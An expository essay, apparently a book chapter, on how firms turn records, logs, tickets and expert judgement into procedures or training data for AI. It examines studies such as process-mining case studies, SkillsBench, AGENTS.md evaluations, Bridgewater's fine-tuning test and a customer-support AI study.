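Deviation rates depend heavily on what an analyst counts. Maddah (2024), in *As Transparent as Possible, System Implementation Governance Using Process Mining*, studied a food manufacturer during the first eight months of a new purchasing system. Only 55 percent of 10,160 cases followed the designed process, but many of the others were unfinished. When Maddah leaves out the unfinished cases, 8,850 cases conform and 1,130 don't. These totals can't both be right, since leaving cases out can't raise the number that conform from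 about 5,600 to 8,850. The counts of individual violations are probably more reliable than the overall rate. The most common violation was entering a purchase order after its invoice, in 576 cases, or about 6 percent, which is close to the figure from Vienna.

Cases that broke the procedure also took 38.7 days longer on average than cases that followed it. Difficult purchases may both take longer and push people into improvising, so the gap doesn't show that following the procedure saves more than a month.

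In *Monitoring Colorectal Cancer Screening at Scale*, Monteiro, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) analysed records of 1.18 million people whom a bowel cancer screening programme in northern Portugal had invited to take a home test. European guidelines recommend that more than 90 percent of people with a positive result go on to have a colonoscopy. Among those whose cases reached primary care after a positive test, only about 60 percent had one within a year.

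The true shortfall may be smaller, because some records may be missing or wrong and the study did not count colonoscopies done after the first year. Monteiro and colleagues also say they can't prove what caused the delays. But a gap of 30 percentage points is too large to blame on poor record-keeping alone, and managers can use the log to decide where to start looking.

The study also illustrates why a map needs updating. A map built from cases that began in 2022 and 2023 could still reproduce nearly all the later cases (its fitness stayed close to 1), but its precision on them was only 0.45, compared with 0.65 for a map built from the later cases themselves. People were apparently using a different mix of the routes that the old map allowed. Some of the difference may also arise because the researchers could not follow the later cases for as long.

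In both periods, three paths covered more than 95 percent of cases. Van der Aalst says such an imbalance is common, and that the rare paths often contain most of the problems. A log may therefore have thousands of examples of routine cases, which the manual probably covers already, but only a few of each exception.

A language model can flag which of the rare paths look wrong. *Detecting Undesired Process Behavior by Means of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) tried this on a well-known log of purchase orders, giving a model the most common paths and examples of deviations found in similar processes. Nobody knew which orders in the log had actually been handled wrongly, so the researchers could judge only whether the model's answers seemed sensible. Firms will often have the same difficulty with their own logs.

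### Old files, email and chat

The firm's correspondence may contain the reasons that are missing from a log. If a manager once wrote to a clerk, "Just pay it, it's not worth my time for £12," an analyst who found that message in the shop's email could understand the unwritten rule better than by studying any number of refunds. The message would give only one manager's opinion, so the analyst would need to check whether others shared it.

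Older correspondence may exist only on paper. To make it searchable, a firm scans each page, turns the image into text with text recognition, and then has a language model pick out details such as the date, the customer and the decision. If the files include dates and case numbers, the firm can also turn them into rows in an event log.

Handwriting used to be a serious obstacle to analysing old records. In *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and It's a Bitter Lesson* (2025), the historian Mark Humphries reports that Google's Gemini 3 got fewer than one character in a hundred wrong on historical English documents, leaving aside capitals and punctuation. This is good enough for letters, where the reader can usually guess a misread word from the rest of the sentence, but less reassuring for account numbers. If each character has a 99 percent chance of being right and errors are independent,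 a ten-digit number will be right about 90 percent of the time. A firm digitising ledgers should therefore also check the figures another way, for example by testing whether each column adds up to its recorded total.

Better text recognition can't recover files that a firm has thrown away. The files it kept may also give a skewed picture of the business, because people tend to keep contracts and records of disputes longer than notes about routine work.

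Firms also search email and chat to find out who knows what. A simple program can collect the conversations about a subject, such as late milk deliveries, and count how often each person's reply ended the discussion. Nobody has to list their expertise, but the method favours people who answer a lot of messages and may miss the person who knows most, if colleagues usually telephone them instead.

A language model can help show how staff settled exceptions by finding messages in which someone asks to depart from the usual procedure, then extracting the request, the decision and any reason given. The records of one exception may be scattered, with a customer's complaint in an email, the discussion in a chat channel and the decision in meeting notes. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of search on simulated chat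 messages, meeting transcripts and documents from a software business. The best system scored about 33 out of 100 on average, and its main weakness was finding the right records. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a firm should still test such a system on old exceptions whose outcome its staff remember.

Software companies are early customers for these tools, because programmers already write down much of what they do. Reflection AI, an American company that develops open models, launched a tool called Asimov in 2025. According to the page for *RL for Autonomous Coding* (Chowdhery, 2025), Asimov combines a company's code with design documents and team discussions, so that engineers can understand their systems and preserve shared knowledge. Engineers can see from the code how a program works, and may learn from the discussions why somebody built it that way.

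### Procedures drafted from tickets and screen recordings

Once a model has found the relevant records, it can also draft the manual. A support department usually keeps a ticket for each customer's problem, with notes on what staff tried. A model can group tickets about the same problem, list the steps in each and draft a procedure from the steps that recur. Staff then correct the draft, as the professionals did in Song and colleagues' experiment. If the draft links each step to the tickets it came from, staff can check a doubtful step against those tickets instead of relying on memory.

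A procedure drafted from the most common steps can omit rare but important ones. For example, if staff check a customer's identity only for refunds above £500, which make up 2 percent of tickets, a model told to keep the usual steps may leave out the check, although it could be the most important step in the procedure.

Screen recordings help when staff don't write notes. The model receives a series of images, often with a record of clicks and typing, and describes what the employee did. Wornow, Narayan and colleagues (2024) tested this with *WONDERBREAD*, a collection of 2,928 demonstrations of office tasks. The best models recovered 88 percent of the steps when they wrote up a video. If every step had an independent 88 percent chance of appearing, a ten-step procedure would be complete about 28 percent of the time. Newer models should miss fewer steps, but an employee who knows the job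 still needs to read the draft, because a newcomer won't notice a missing step.

The models did much worse when they had to check whether someone had completed a task. A firm that wants to use recordings to enforce a procedure therefore needs a different test from a firm that only wants a first draft of the manual.

A recording also shows only one route through the task. If the employee glances at an address, sees nothing unusual and moves on, the video may not show that she checked it. She could easily explain this if someone asked her to talk while she worked, but she would then have to put some of her work into words, which the recording was supposed to avoid.

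### What the records leave out

Even a firm that keeps every file and message will lose what people say in person or by phone. Ioannis Antonoglou, the co-founder and chief technology officer of Reflection AI, raised this problem in an interview with Semafor in October 2026. *The AI era will redefine business* (Albergotti, 2026) reports his view that companies must find new ways to measure and carry out their work. *Data captures the output, not the work* (Neely, 2026) quotes his explanation of why so much context is missing: "we jump on a call, or someone shared something or said something."

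Antonoglou's company sells models and tools to businesses that want to change how they work, so he has an interest in persuading businesses that they need to change. But his point agrees with what Orr saw among the Xerox technicians, whose most useful conversations took place over lunch. The point is also slightly awkward for his company, because the tool it sells for reading team discussions can read only those that somebody typed or transcribed.

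Records also tend to omit the options that people rejected. A clerk may have considered offering store credit or a repair before giving a refund, but the log contains only the refund. If she persuaded the customer to keep the item, there may be no case at all. An AI trained on the log would therefore have no examples of how to avoid a refund, despite having many of how to pay one.

The reasons for a decision also often go unrecorded, because whoever made it already knew them. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* gives the example of a policy that tells staff to show empathy to an upset customer before discussing a solution. One customer only wanted to know how much money he would get back, and repeated sympathy made him angrier. If the firm records only that the call failed, it may conclude that staff should show less empathy. The more useful lesson is to find out first whether a customer wants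 sympathy or a figure, but someone has to notice this before the firm can record it.

People may also keep their failures out of the record on purpose. The paper points out that a permanent history of mistakes with names attached can make staff less candid, so the cases that would best show where a rule fails may be the least likely to be recorded. Xerox had put technicians' names on their tips to encourage contributions, but those tips described successes.

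Logs, by contrast, do record bad habits. A model trained to copy practice in the Portuguese screening programme would learn that about four in ten of the people followed up after a positive test go without a colonoscopy for at least a year. One trained on purchasing records from Vienna or the food manufacturer would learn that it is sometimes normal to place an order after the invoice arrives. Researchers could recognize these as problems because a written guideline, set of rules or process design already existed.

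### Richer records and outcomes

Some of these gaps would narrow if firms recorded more. They can transcribe calls and meetings, and add a box where staff explain why they departed from the procedure. They can also record the connections between cases. In an ordinary log, a clerk who splits a £45 refund into three refunds of £15 appears to have handled three small cases, none of which needs a manager. Van der Aalst describes newer "object-centric" logs, in which one event can refer to several things. If all three refunds referred to the same receipt and customer, the split would be easy to see.

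Recording more also changes what people do. Some staff will object to being recorded, and others will take sensitive conversations into the corridor. Transcribing every meeting could then give a firm a much fuller record of routine discussions while making the difficult ones harder to find. If staff are given a box for reasons, busy people will type "other" instead of explaining their decisions.

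A more ambitious reply is that AI may not need to know how experts think, because it might be able to learn a job from its outcomes alone, and then the missing context would not matter. Neely raises this possibility but sees little evidence for or against it. Outcome data would still help a model recognise bad habits in the records. If the screening log also included the cancers found and how advanced they were, as Monteiro and colleagues suggest, a model would have some information about the harm from missed colonoscopies and would not have to treat them as normal practice.

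The shop would want to know whether letting small refunds skip approval loses money. Suppose each approval costs £2 of a manager's time and the average small refund is £12. Approval is then worthwhile only if the manager would stop more than one in six small refunds. The shop can record how many of the 130 later turned out to be false claims, but not how many she would have caught. If no small refund ever went to a manager, even a careful log contains no reviewed refunds to compare them with. The shop could find out by sending every fifth small refund to a manager for a few months, though it would then be experimenting with its practice as well as recording it.

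## Controlled tests: written instructions against learning from examples

A firm might either write down a practice or train a model on examples of it. To find out which works better, researchers can try both on the same new cases and score the answers. Few have done this with real business work, partly because somebody must first decide which answers are right.

### Bridgewater's reading test

Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund, wanted AI to pick out the documents its investors should read. Its AIA Labs tested several ways of doing this and published the results in June 2026 with Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati.

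Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes six tasks:

- decide whether a financial article is relevant to a senior investor
- decide whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are heading
- decide whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question
- decide whether a research document is all recurring boilerplate or also has one-off analysis, and find the last page of that analysis
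- find where the boilerplate begins in a document
- find where the boilerplate begins in an email

Investors do these things easily but have trouble explaining how. For example, they rejected an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland and accepted one about American shares falling after he threatened China with tariffs, although both mix geopolitics and finance.

Versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini averaged about 50 percent accuracy when the prompt only stated the task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote fuller instructions and reframed some of the tasks. For example, they replaced two labels with three: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. They did this because an article about a small company's stock market debut is financial but won't interest an investor who bets on whole economies. These changes raised accuracy to the mid-70s, and software that searches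 for better wording could not raise it further. The best model, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies as GPT 5.5, reached 78.2 percent. Investors wanted at least 80 percent before they would trust a system in their daily work.

To train its own model, Bridgewater first bought labels from contractors who were not investors. Models trained on these labels did badly, and the researchers found that many of the labels were wrong. Having investors relabel everything would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a model on the contractors' labels and then had it label the same documents again. An investor decided the label wherever the model's answer differed from the contractor's. Because the model had been trained on the contractors' labels, a difference probably meant that the document was hard to label or that the contractor had made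 a mistake.

The scheme works best for careless errors that follow no pattern. If the contractors had consistently marked small stock market debuts as interesting, the model would have learned to do the same, and no investor would have seen the disagreement. The researchers used the scheme only to clean the training data and scored the finished model on separate documents.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each document, and the training program makes the better attempts more likely. In the final version, each attempt scores

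*r* = *R* − *β* × average(log *p*ₘ − log *p*ₜ)

where *R* is the reward for a correct answer, and *p*ₘ and *p*ₜ are the probabilities that the model and a "teacher" assign to each fragment of the attempt. The teacher is an earlier copy of the model, and *β* sets how heavily the program penalizes the model for drifting away from it. The program subtracts the average score from each attempt's score to see which attempts did better than usual. Every 20 steps it makes the current model the new teacher, but only if accuracy on a separate set of documents has reached a new high.

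Qwen scored 44.8 percent before training. A standard form of reinforcement learning raised its score to 73.5 percent, which was still worse than GPT 5.5 with a good prompt. It reached 84.7 percent after the researchers added the teacher, changed how the program weighted each attempt, and trained on the six tasks in rotation instead of mixing them. Removing any one of these changes lowered accuracy to between 72 and 75 percent. So training on examples beat written instructions only when done by people who knew a good deal about training models.

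The companies say that the trained model makes 29.8 percent fewer mistakes than the best frontier model, GPT 5.5, and their arithmetic is right. GPT 5.5 got 21.8 percent of its answers wrong and the trained model 15.3 percent, a difference of 6.5 points, which is 29.8 percent of 21.8. The trained model also cost about a fourteenth as much to run.

It is harder to tell whether the 6.5-point difference is dependable, because the companies don't report a margin of error or how many documents they tested. If each model had labelled a separate random sample of 200 documents, the standard error of the difference would be nearly 4 points, and a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 documents each, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, and chance would be a poor explanation.

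### What the words did and what the examples did

Good written instructions raised the prompted models from about 50 percent to the mid-70s, and to 78.2 in the best case. The trained model scored only 6.5 points higher than that best case, although the investors supposedly could not explain their judgement. Bridgewater's article still presents the result as a victory for examples over words, because a prompt "can only convey the intuition an expert is able to put into words."

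The 6.5-point gap doesn't measure precisely how much the examples helped, because it compares two different models. Qwen may be weaker than GPT 5.5 to begin with, in which case the examples helped more than the gap suggests. The companies don't report results for Qwen with the experts' best prompt, or for GPT 5.5 with a few hundred labelled documents in its prompt. Either test would have helped separate the effect of the examples from the difference between the models.

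Experts also had to put some things into words for the trained model, because they had to define the tasks and settle disputed cases. They never had to explain why Greenland was uninteresting, but somebody had to notice that "relevant" and "interesting" were different and give each a label. This is less work than writing a manual, and probably more pleasant, but it still takes experts' time.

Bridgewater has been writing down its rules for nearly fifty years. 华尔街见闻's *桥水的“AI改革”*, a Chinese account of a talk by Bridgewater staff, describes a yellow legal pad from 1980 that held the fund's first bond-trading system. The founder, Ray Dalio, wanted the reasoning behind every trade written down so that others could find fault with it. When the fund learned something, it crossed out an old rule and wrote a new one. Its staff say they did not need to write a knowledge base for AI because they already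 had one. The fund seems to have trained a model on judgements mainly in areas its written rules did not cover.

The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes that the comparison is not independent and that both Bridgewater and Thinking Machines Lab have an interest in the result. Thinking Machines Lab sells Tinker, the service Bridgewater used to train the model. Two weeks later, the lab released its own open model, *Inkling*, which customers can fine-tune on Tinker.

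The article also argues that newer models were hardly improving at these tasks, because GPT 5.4 cost 43 percent more than GPT 5.2 and was only slightly more accurate. That comparison covers too little progress to predict much from. Much stronger models have come out since June, and neither company seems to have published a re-test. A newer model with the same prompt might well pass 80 percent, though its price would still matter in a comparison with the trained model.

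### Skill files written by people

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much skill files help by giving agents the same 87 tasks with and without them. The tasks came from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and office work, and all but six would take a human specialist at least an hour. A program checked the results, and an agent passed only if it met every requirement. Human contributors supplied the skill files, which had to explain how to handle a class of problems without giving away the answer to the test task.

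Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands. With skill files, the average pass rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 67.3 percent with the files and 51.5 percent without.

In one task, agents had to use river records to find the places at risk of flooding. Without a skill file, they improvised their own statistical methods and passed 1.9 percent of the time. The pass rate rose to 68.5 percent when a few lines of text in a skill file named the US Geological Survey's method and gave the commands for running it. The method was neither secret nor hard for experts to describe, but the agents hadn't been told about it, like the pizza stores that never heard about the pepperoni trick.

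Skill files helped least in mathematics and software engineering, perhaps because the models had already learned most of the relevant procedures in training. They helped most in natural science, where the pass rate rose from 42.0 to 70.8 percent. This is good evidence that written instructions help models, but mostly with knowledge that someone can write down.

Tasks with short or medium-length files gained about 20 points, while the five tasks with the longest files gained less than one. Five tasks are too few to prove much, and the researchers didn't test long and short files on the same task, so the longest files may have belonged to tasks where a file was less useful. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about giving an agent a 750-page operating manual.

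On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the files. In some of these, the agent followed an elaborate method prescribed in the file when a simpler one would have worked. Ryle's chess player had the same trouble with good maxims that didn't fit the position. Li and colleagues suggest that people writing these files state when a procedure does not apply and offer a simpler alternative. That should help, although by Ryle's argument the agent must then judge whether the exception applies.

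The benchmark also tested the files under favourable conditions. Their average quality score was 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for publicly shared skill files, and each agent had only the few files meant for its task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) used 84 SkillsBench tasks and found that performance fell substantially when agents had to decide which files to open and when irrelevant files were mixed in with the useful ones.

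### Skill files written by models

If models could write equally good files for themselves, firms would not need people to write them. Li and colleagues tested this in two stages. First, an agent read the task, looked around the computer it would run on, and wrote skill files without solving the task. Then a fresh agent tried to solve the task with those files. All three combinations they tested did worse than with no files at all:

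| Harness and model | No skill files | Model-written files | Human-curated files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The researchers examined some of the runs to find out why. In ten of twelve runs with Codex and Gemini, the second agent never opened the files, so their contents can't have made any difference. In Claude Code, both stages ran in the same session, and writing the files sometimes used up effort that should have gone into the task. The low scores are therefore partly a result of the test's design.

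Some of the files also presented errors as fact. For a task about a three-dimensional scan, the first agent wrote in its file that the measurements were in millimetres, and the second agent reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human contributor had warned against this assumption in their own file. The example is less clear now, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the check to accept the millimetre reading as well. The best result for a model-written file was no more encouraging, because the first agent had in effect written an answer key for that one task.

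*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that model-written files lowered the pass rate by an average of 1.3 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, compared with 8 to 11.5 points in the later one. Such a large difference suggests that the effect depends heavily on how the files are written and delivered.

The first agent was also not allowed to do the task. This matters because an agent that writes a procedure without trying it can offer only general knowledge, which the second agent, using the same model, already has. Taylor, by contrast, got into a boiler before he wrote the card for cleaning it, and Turner had worked the grill.

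### Context files for programmers' agents

Software teams have been running a large, informal version of this experiment. More than 60,000 public code projects contain a context file, often called AGENTS.md, that tells AI agents how the project is organized, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. Some developers write the file themselves, and others have an agent generate it.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these context files help agents fix bugs and add features. They used 300 tasks from well-known Python projects that had no such file and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. They ran four agents: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each agent attempted the tasks without a context file and with a model-generated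 one. On the lesser-known projects, each also attempted them with the developers' own file.

Model-written files lowered the success rate by about 0.5 points on the well-known projects and 2 points on the others, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. All of these changes were small enough to be due to chance. The developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones (*p* = 0.038), but this was one of four comparisons, so the evidence is moderate. Model-written files also raised the cost of each task by 20 to 23 percent.

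The agents did use the files. They used a particular tool for installing software 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. With a file, they also ran more tests and read more of the code, which accounts for much of the extra cost. Most files included an overview of the project, but this did not help agents find the right part of the code any sooner. Agents can look through the code themselves, so a summary written by a model adds little. Files written by stronger models were not consistently better.

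*Knowledge Activation* cites a study in which context files cut agents' running time by 28 percent and the amount of text they processed by 16 percent. Other work may have found that context files raise costs because the files reached the agents in a different way or at a different time. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) criticizes earlier work on efficiency for not controlling these factors, and compares giving an agent the whole file at the start with pointing it to relevant pages.

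Success in these tests meant that the finished code passed its checks. A team may have written its context file for another reason, such as making everyone use the same installation tool, and for that purpose the file worked well even if the agent fixed no more bugs. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore advise developers to leave out the overview and include only requirements that an agent could not learn from the project.

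### Notes from an agent's own past runs

Models write better notes for themselves when they have experience to write about. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) had models solve a series of problems, reading their notes before each one and revising them afterward to keep methods and pieces of code that seemed useful. Nobody told the models whether their answers were right.

One test used the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4o solved about 10 percent of these puzzles without notes and 99 percent with them. It had written a short program that tried the possible combinations and saved it in its notes, so it could reuse the program on every later puzzle. On a set of difficult school mathematics competitions, notes more than doubled the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

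These are old models, and the Game of 24 suits the method very well because one trick solves every puzzle and the model can check its own answer by doing the arithmetic. An agent that grants a customer credit may not learn for months whether it chose well, and in the meantime it could fill its notes with bad advice. But the test shows that a model can write a useful procedure without a person describing the work, provided it has tried the work and can tell when it has succeeded.

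Researchers are now applying the same idea to skill files by having agents revise them as they work. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) tests one such method on SkillsBench but cautions against comparing its scores with those published for two similar methods, because some of the benchmark's tasks have since changed. It will be hard to say which method is best until researchers test them all on the same tasks.

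### Describing experts without asking them

A firm usually has records of its experts' work as well as its agents'. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could read such records and write a better guide than the experts had written. Each conversation in the study came from an online mathematics lesson for young children and ended with a child's mistake. The data included the original tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given.

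The researchers who collected the data had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step guide. In it, the tutor infers the type of error, chooses a strategy and identifies the intention behind it, picking from a list of options at each step. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o read 320 of the conversations and write its own guide to how the experts thought. Its guide had eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt.

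They then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics. After they dropped those who didn't follow the instructions, 456 people remained, and each replied to five mistakes. Everyone first saw three examples of experts' replies, and some also had one of the guides. A model scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for how caring it was.

Human novices scored 0.84 points below the experts with only the examples, 0.43 below with the guide from the interviews, and about level with GPT-4o's guide. Three examples without an explanation evidently taught them little, though these scores don't show how they would have done with three hundred.

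GPT-4o also wrote a guide without seeing any conversations, and that guide helped people about as much as the interview guide. GPT-4o therefore seems to have learned something from the conversations. But the guide based on conversations improved on the interview guide mainly in how caring people's replies were, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's guide included an instruction to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60 percent of the replies from people using it opened with something like "Good try."

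Cho and colleagues see this as support for Polanyi's view that experts know more than they can tell. Another explanation fits at least as well. The experts could put this strategy into words, since the interview guide already included encouraging the child, but the guide listed it as just one of many strategies. GPT-4o put it second after seeing the experts do it repeatedly.

Similarly, when GPT-4o itself wrote the replies, general tips from a college's website for tutors gave about the same overall quality as the guide from the conversations. The conversation guide did produce more useful replies, by 0.4 to 0.6 points, so it contained something about teaching mathematics. It was not much better than the college's tips at making a tutor sound kind.

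A model assigned the scores, which is a weakness, though eight people with tutoring experience ranked a sample of replies in a similar order. They agreed with the model more closely about care than about usefulness, which presumably matters more to a child who needs help with subtraction. Nobody measured whether children learned more. The method also needed a capable model and enough conversations. With Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, the guide from the interviews worked better, and guides based on only one to three conversations gave unstable results.

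Even so, this is the most encouraging test for a firm with good records and experts who are too busy to write. The experts did not have to explain themselves, but they had to supply model answers to hundreds of mistakes, and the novices still got a page of written instructions.

### From a scored task to a whole job

Bridgewater wants to do much more than sort documents. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, the fund's own version of the article, describes a plan to build "a fully functional artificial investor" that can do everything the fund's human investors do. An investor who has found the right document must still decide what it implies, how much money to risk on it and when to admit she was wrong. These decisions are much harder to score, because a good bet can lose money for years and a foolish one can pay off by luck.

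An average score also treats all mistakes as equal. Suppose an investor receives 200 documents, of which 10 matter. One model misses 2 of the 10 and makes no other mistakes, so its accuracy is 99 percent. Another finds all 10 but also selects 10 that don't matter, so its accuracy is 95 percent. Most investors would prefer the second, since ten irrelevant articles take a few minutes to read and a missed central bank announcement could cost millions. Bridgewater also reports the F1 score, which combines the share of relevant documents that a model finds with the share of its choices that are relevant, but F1 also favours the first model, by 0.89 to 0.67. Somebody who knows the business has to decide how serious each kind of mistake is.

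Researchers also clarify tasks before they use them in a test. Many of the original descriptions of the 138 tasks that Gloaguen and colleagues collected were too vague to use, and some were blank. They had a model rewrite each one as a detailed specification, which was necessary for a fair test. But a new programmer who receives a blank description has to find out what her colleagues meant, and learning whom to ask may take longer than learning any other part of the job.

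Scored tests also usually keep the rules fixed. If a dispute over Greenland began to move share prices, Bridgewater's fine-tuned model would keep rejecting articles about it until investors labelled new examples or overrode it with an instruction. A test on documents from the same period as the training data can't measure how often this would happen.

A high test score does not always make a tool useful at work. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* cites a study of a hospital where several AI tools had high measured accuracy but disappointed the people who tried them. Managers eventually traced the problem to the difference between the answers experts give and the know-how they use to reach them. A doctor who is unsure about a scan can order another one or call a colleague, but a test that records only her final diagnosis doesn't measure whether a tool can recognize when to do either.

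## Workplace studies: whether newcomers perform better with AI trained on colleagues' work

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied whether an AI assistant trained on colleagues' past chats could help customer support agents. They followed 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, at a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small American firms. Chats lasted about 40 minutes on average, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong. A newcomer may spend time on the wrong problem even with the manual open.

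Companies with contact centres have good reason to want newcomers to learn faster. By industry estimates, about 60 percent of agents leave each year, and replacing one costs an American firm $10,000 to $20,000.

### How the assistant learned

A separate AI company built the assistant on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The company fine-tuned the model on past chats labelled with their results, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by the best agents. Those agents tended to ask more questions before offering a solution, and the model could learn to do the same from the chats without anyone describing the habit.

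The AI company set some standards by further training the model to prefer replies that showed empathy, offered suitable technical documents and avoided unprofessional language. But nobody wrote rules for when to ask another question or how to calm an angry customer.

During a chat, the agent saw suggested replies and sometimes a link to the company's technical documentation. She could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. The assistant suggested nothing on topics with too little training data.

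The new support agent still received written advice, but the AI assistant wrote it for the customer she was talking to and proposed her next move. The novice tutors in Cho and colleagues' study had to work out how one page of advice applied to each child's mistake, much as Ryle's chess player had to choose among his maxims. The support agent didn't have to do this, but she might never learn the principle behind a suggestion, and her manager had no page on which to look it up.

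### Comparing agents with and without the assistant

The company introduced the assistant gradually, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Each agent first had to attend a three-hour session, and only two people ran these sessions, alongside their other work. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions to avoid disrupting service. As a result, some agents had the assistant months before teammates who did the same job. On average, 5 percent of a team had access in October 2020 and 70 percent by January 2021.

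Suppose one agent gets the assistant in November and goes from solving 2.0 problems an hour to 2.5. Over the same weeks, a teammate who is still waiting for her session goes from 2.0 to 2.2, perhaps because customers are asking easier questions. The assistant then gets credit for 0.3. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made this comparison for all the agents at once with the equation

*y*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *δ*ₜ + *βA*ᵢₜ + *γX*ᵢₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

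where *y*ᵢₜ is the number of problems agent *i* solves per hour in month *t*. The term *α*ᵢ is her own usual level, and *δ*ₜ covers whatever affects everyone that month, such as tax season. *A*ᵢₜ is 0 before she gets the assistant and 1 afterwards, *X*ᵢₜ allows for how long she has been in the job, and *ε*ᵢₜ is what remains unexplained. The effect of the assistant is *β*.

The estimated gain depends heavily on what the researchers allowed for. Agents with the assistant solved 2.5 problems an hour, 47 percent more than the 1.7 solved by agents who never got it. But the agents who got it had already been solving 2.0 an hour beforehand. When the researchers allowed only for the month and location, they estimated a gain of 24 percent. When they also compared each agent with herself and allowed for her experience, the estimate fell to 15 percent.

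Managers assigned agents to sessions, so they may have favoured agents who were about to improve anyway. To check, the researchers estimated the effect from the dates when each agent's company, office and team first got access, which don't depend on whom the manager picked. This raised the estimated gain from 0.30 to 0.55 problems an hour. The company had also run a randomized pilot with about 50 agents. The researchers had no record of who was in its control group, so they compared the pilot's users with all other agents and found a similar effect.

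### Who gained

The average chat became 3.7 minutes (8.5 percent) shorter, and agents handled about 15 percent more chats an hour. Shorter chats alone would have raised that number by only about 9 percent, so part of the gain probably came from agents handling more chats at once. The share of problems solved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82 percent, an increase that could be due to chance, and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

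Newcomers gained much more than the average agent. Agents with less than a month in the job solved 0.7 more problems an hour, while those with more than a year's experience showed no gain. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36 percent, and the most skilled fifth did not improve. The published average gain is 15 percent, and the manuscript of November 2024 reports a gain of about 30 percent for less skilled and less experienced agents. The figures often given in news reports, 14 percent on average and 34 percent for novices, come from the 2023 working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

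New agents solved about 1.8 problems an hour when they started. They reached 2.5 after two months with the AI assistant, compared with eight to ten months without it. A third group got the assistant in their fifth month. Until then they had improved at the same rate as the agents without it, and afterwards they began to improve like the agents who had always had it. This suggests that the agents who started with the assistant did not improve faster just because they were better recruits.

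The best agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems with the assistant, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say its suggestions may have distracted these agents, or tempted them to send an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. The agents still followed more suggestions over time. Because the AI company kept training the assistant on the best agents' chats, this could leave later versions with fewer new answers to learn from, as with Stack Overflow. But the researchers saw no decline in the assistant's usefulness during the study.

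### Whether the know-how came from colleagues

If the assistant passed on the best agents' know-how, newcomers should have started to write like them. The researchers used software to score how similar two texts were in meaning, with 1 for identical. Chats by the most and least skilled agents scored 0.55 against each other without the assistant and 0.61 with it. Even an agent's own chats from different months scored only 0.67, so the assistant closed about half the gap that it could be expected to close. The least skilled agents changed their writing most.

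This is limited evidence of learning, because a newcomer who sends replies from a model trained on the best agents' chats will sound more like them even if she learns nothing. The researchers acknowledge that the topics of the chats may also have changed.

The assistant did more than save agents typing, since the content of their messages also changed after they got it. Saved typing should also have shortened everyone's chats, but the best agents' chats got no shorter. Slow typists had more to gain, though, and newcomers may type more slowly while they are unsure what to say.

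Better English may also explain part of the gain. The researchers had a language model score the agents' writing for clarity and for how native it sounded. Both scores rose, more so for agents in the Philippines than for those in the United States. GPT-3 could write idiomatic English before it was trained on the company's chats, so this improvement may not have come from colleagues at all.

The links to documents could also have helped. Chats about the most common subjects, payroll and account access, became about 10 percent shorter, compared with 14 percent for moderately unusual problems and 11 percent for the rarest. The assistant had been trained on enough examples of the moderately unusual problems to be useful, while most agents had seen few. But these are also the problems for which agents would otherwise have had to search the documentation. If an agent who has never set up a wage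 deduction for child support finds the right page sooner, she is learning from a written description, and the AI has only helped her find it.

The study can't separate these effects, because agents received the suggested replies and the links together. To separate them, the company could have given some agents only the links and others suggestions from ordinary GPT-3. It is reasonable to think that some know-how moved from the best agents to newcomers, but without such a test we can't assume that it accounts for the whole 15 percent.

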